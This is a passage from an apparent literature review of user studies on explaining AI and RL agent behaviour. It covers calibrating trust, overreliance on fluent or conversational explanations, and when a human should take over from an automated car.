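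In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) instead choose the recordings that best reveal an agent's policy. They train a simple model on five recorded episodes and check how well it predicts the agent's actions elsewhere. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly recombines the most successful sets of episodes to find better sets.

They tested this on a car that drove well in three lanes but, in the leftmost lane, only accelerated or only slowed down. The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of episodes, then chose in which of two paused scenes they would take over. Those who had seen the high-scoring set chose better (p = 0.02). All participants saw some episodes, so there is no way to tell how much the high-scoring set helped compared with seeing none. In a pilot study, participants who had seen an agent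 crash tended to look for another crash when they tried to recognise that agent, and paid less attention to its speed and lane changes.

### Telling people about limits

Telling users what a system can't do would be simpler. The recent experiments on this used predictive models, which make one prediction at a time, rather than RL agents.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the public each judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Before that, they received one of five introductions:

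- no example predictions
- examples of confident predictions
- examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction

Only the introduction with the demonstration produced significantly different trust ratings from the one without examples. Surprisingly, it raised them, from about 67 to 73 out of 100. Perhaps people trust a system more if its makers are open about its weaknesses. The introduction also had a significant effect on how well trust matched the AI's performance, but only for three of the six measures of performance.

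Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, probably because participants never learned the correct diagnoses and so could not tell for certain when the AI was wrong.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction only about 3%. But part of the set's effect arose because the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have differed even if everyone had rated their trust at 70. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%. The study also measured only what people said and didn't require them to decide whether to act on the AI's advice.

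Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied a narrower limit, the information missing from a particular explanation. They first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. Participants read the chart correctly, but some concluded that the applicant should increase any factor that had lowered the score. The chart does not show how the score would respond to such a change. When participants needed information that an explanation lacked, they tended to fill the gap with assumptions about how it worked. Access to other explanations did not reliably correct these assumptions, and some participants took the other explanations as confirmation of their mistake.

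Explanation Navigator is a chat tool designed to prevent this. An LLM checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the tool states why and shows an explanation that can. In an online experiment, 316 people studied two practice cases with the full tool, with a version that only stated why the explanation could not answer, or with no tool. They then answered ten questions about new cases without help. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation":

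| Explanation | Right without a tool | Right after limits only | Right after full tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of each factor's contribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve of how the score changes with one factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the chart, the full tool also raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 68% to 80%, so participants did not simply learn to answer "cannot tell" more often. But people who used the full tool spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least five questions per practice case, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. Xuan and colleagues also did not test whether better understanding led to better reliance.

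Users could easily misunderstand an RL agent in the same way. A passenger who reads "I observed a pedestrian, so I brake" may conclude that the car brakes for every pedestrian, although the sentence describes one decision. A tool could include a note that the explanation covers only that decision and let the passenger search for recordings in which the car did not brake for a pedestrian.

### Do fluent explanations cause overreliance?

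A chat tool that corrects misunderstandings may also make the AI more convincing. One reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained. A fluent conversation could strengthen the illusion and lead people to follow wrong advice.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their decisions. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also examine it with five explanation methods, through a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, a similar chat that referred to the participant's own reasons, or an open-ended chat with GPT-4.

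| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed chat | Chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

This resembles the invented example of the persuasive explanation. Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, but much of the extra reliance was misplaced, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

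The evidence that fluency made things worse is weaker. People kept their own right answers significantly less often with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard, but the difference from the fixed chat was not significant. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice across ten applications. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up, after preregistering the rest of the experiment. The people who used it were worst at resisting wrong advice, but they did not report more trust than the other groups with explanations, and if anything reported slightly less.

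In a smaller experiment, chat did not improve people's performance. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model deliberately trained on too little data. Participants practised on 16 cases and saw the correct number after each one. During practice, they could consult either an LLM chat or a page of fixed questions and answers. They then made predictions without the chat or the page.

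Participants' average error was 101 bikes after the chat and 98 after the fixed page, compared with 121 for the model alone. They identified where the model tended to go wrong 34% of the time after the chat and 31% after the page, compared with 17% for guessing. Neither difference between the groups was significant, and participants made only modest use of the help. With 42 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not measure overreliance. It does show that people can outperform a faulty model when they get feedback and know something about the subject, such as that few people cycle in high winds.

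People may follow an AI's bad advice because they accept its explanations passively. If so, making them more active should reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own decision or wait 30 seconds.

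| | No AI | Shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and they still did worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong. Judging from the published averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% if they had to think first. Those who had to think first therefore seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad.

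In one experiment, people who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong answers more often, and the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. But everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations caused overreliance. He et al. provide better evidence on this because they included a comparison group that received only advice.

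Buçinca and colleagues also did not test exploration, which lets people investigate an AI's advice for themselves. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could do this and had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, but they still relied on the AI too much. Deciding first may have reduced their overreliance somewhat, but this can't be checked because no group saw the advice immediately.

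The effect of exploration may depend on what users look for. He and colleagues' tools mainly helped people examine why the AI had reached its answer, which gave them more reasons to accept it. The chat about participants' own reasons was meant to counter this but brought no significant improvement. ASQ-IT's users instead looked for evidence that could disprove their idea of what was wrong with the agent. No experiment has directly compared these two kinds of exploration.

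### When the agent acts over many steps

The gap between what people say and what they do probably exists when they deal with RL agents too. Huang and colleagues found one among people watching RL agents drive. *ACTER* (2024) found another when it tested explanations of crashes on a simulated motorway. The explanations showed how a different series of earlier actions could have changed the outcome. People rated them better than the alternatives, but the explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failure. The paper notes that the task, unlike a loan application, required reasoning about long chains of events.

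A driver has less time to think than a loan officer, who can take a minute over a decision. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react has to decide whether to brake when the pedestrian is about 27 metres away, but even a well-trained self-braking car may not start to slow until about 20 metres. The driver therefore can't wait to see whether the car will brake, and needs to know beforehand whether it handles this kind of crossing. During driver training, designers could ask drivers to think first, for example by predicting what the car will do in a critical state before they see the answer.

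Errors also build up. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a dangerous mistake. About 63% of drives lasting 100 seconds would contain at least one such mistake. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a bad decision can put the car in a situation it handles even worse. Someone who judges each decision separately may therefore think the car is almost perfect and wrongly let it drive.

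Taking over has costs of its own. In Menkes and colleagues' model, the human takes over for $h$ steps at a cost of $c$, and then the agent continues. Ignoring later interventions, taking over in state $s$ is worthwhile if

$$V_{\text{human},h}(s) - c > V_{\text{agent}}(s)$$

where the two values are the expected future reward with and without the intervention. Suppose a collision costs 100 points, taking over costs 5 and everything else is equal. The driver should then take over if this makes a collision at least 5 percentage points less likely. To judge this, they need to know how the agent performs in this particular situation, how well they would do themselves, and whether the agent can cope with the position in which they hand back control. Menkes and colleagues tested only whether people could pick the right scene for an intervention. Their participants did not drive, and neither did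 Huang and colleagues', so these studies leave open whether explanations help people take over successfully from a moving car.
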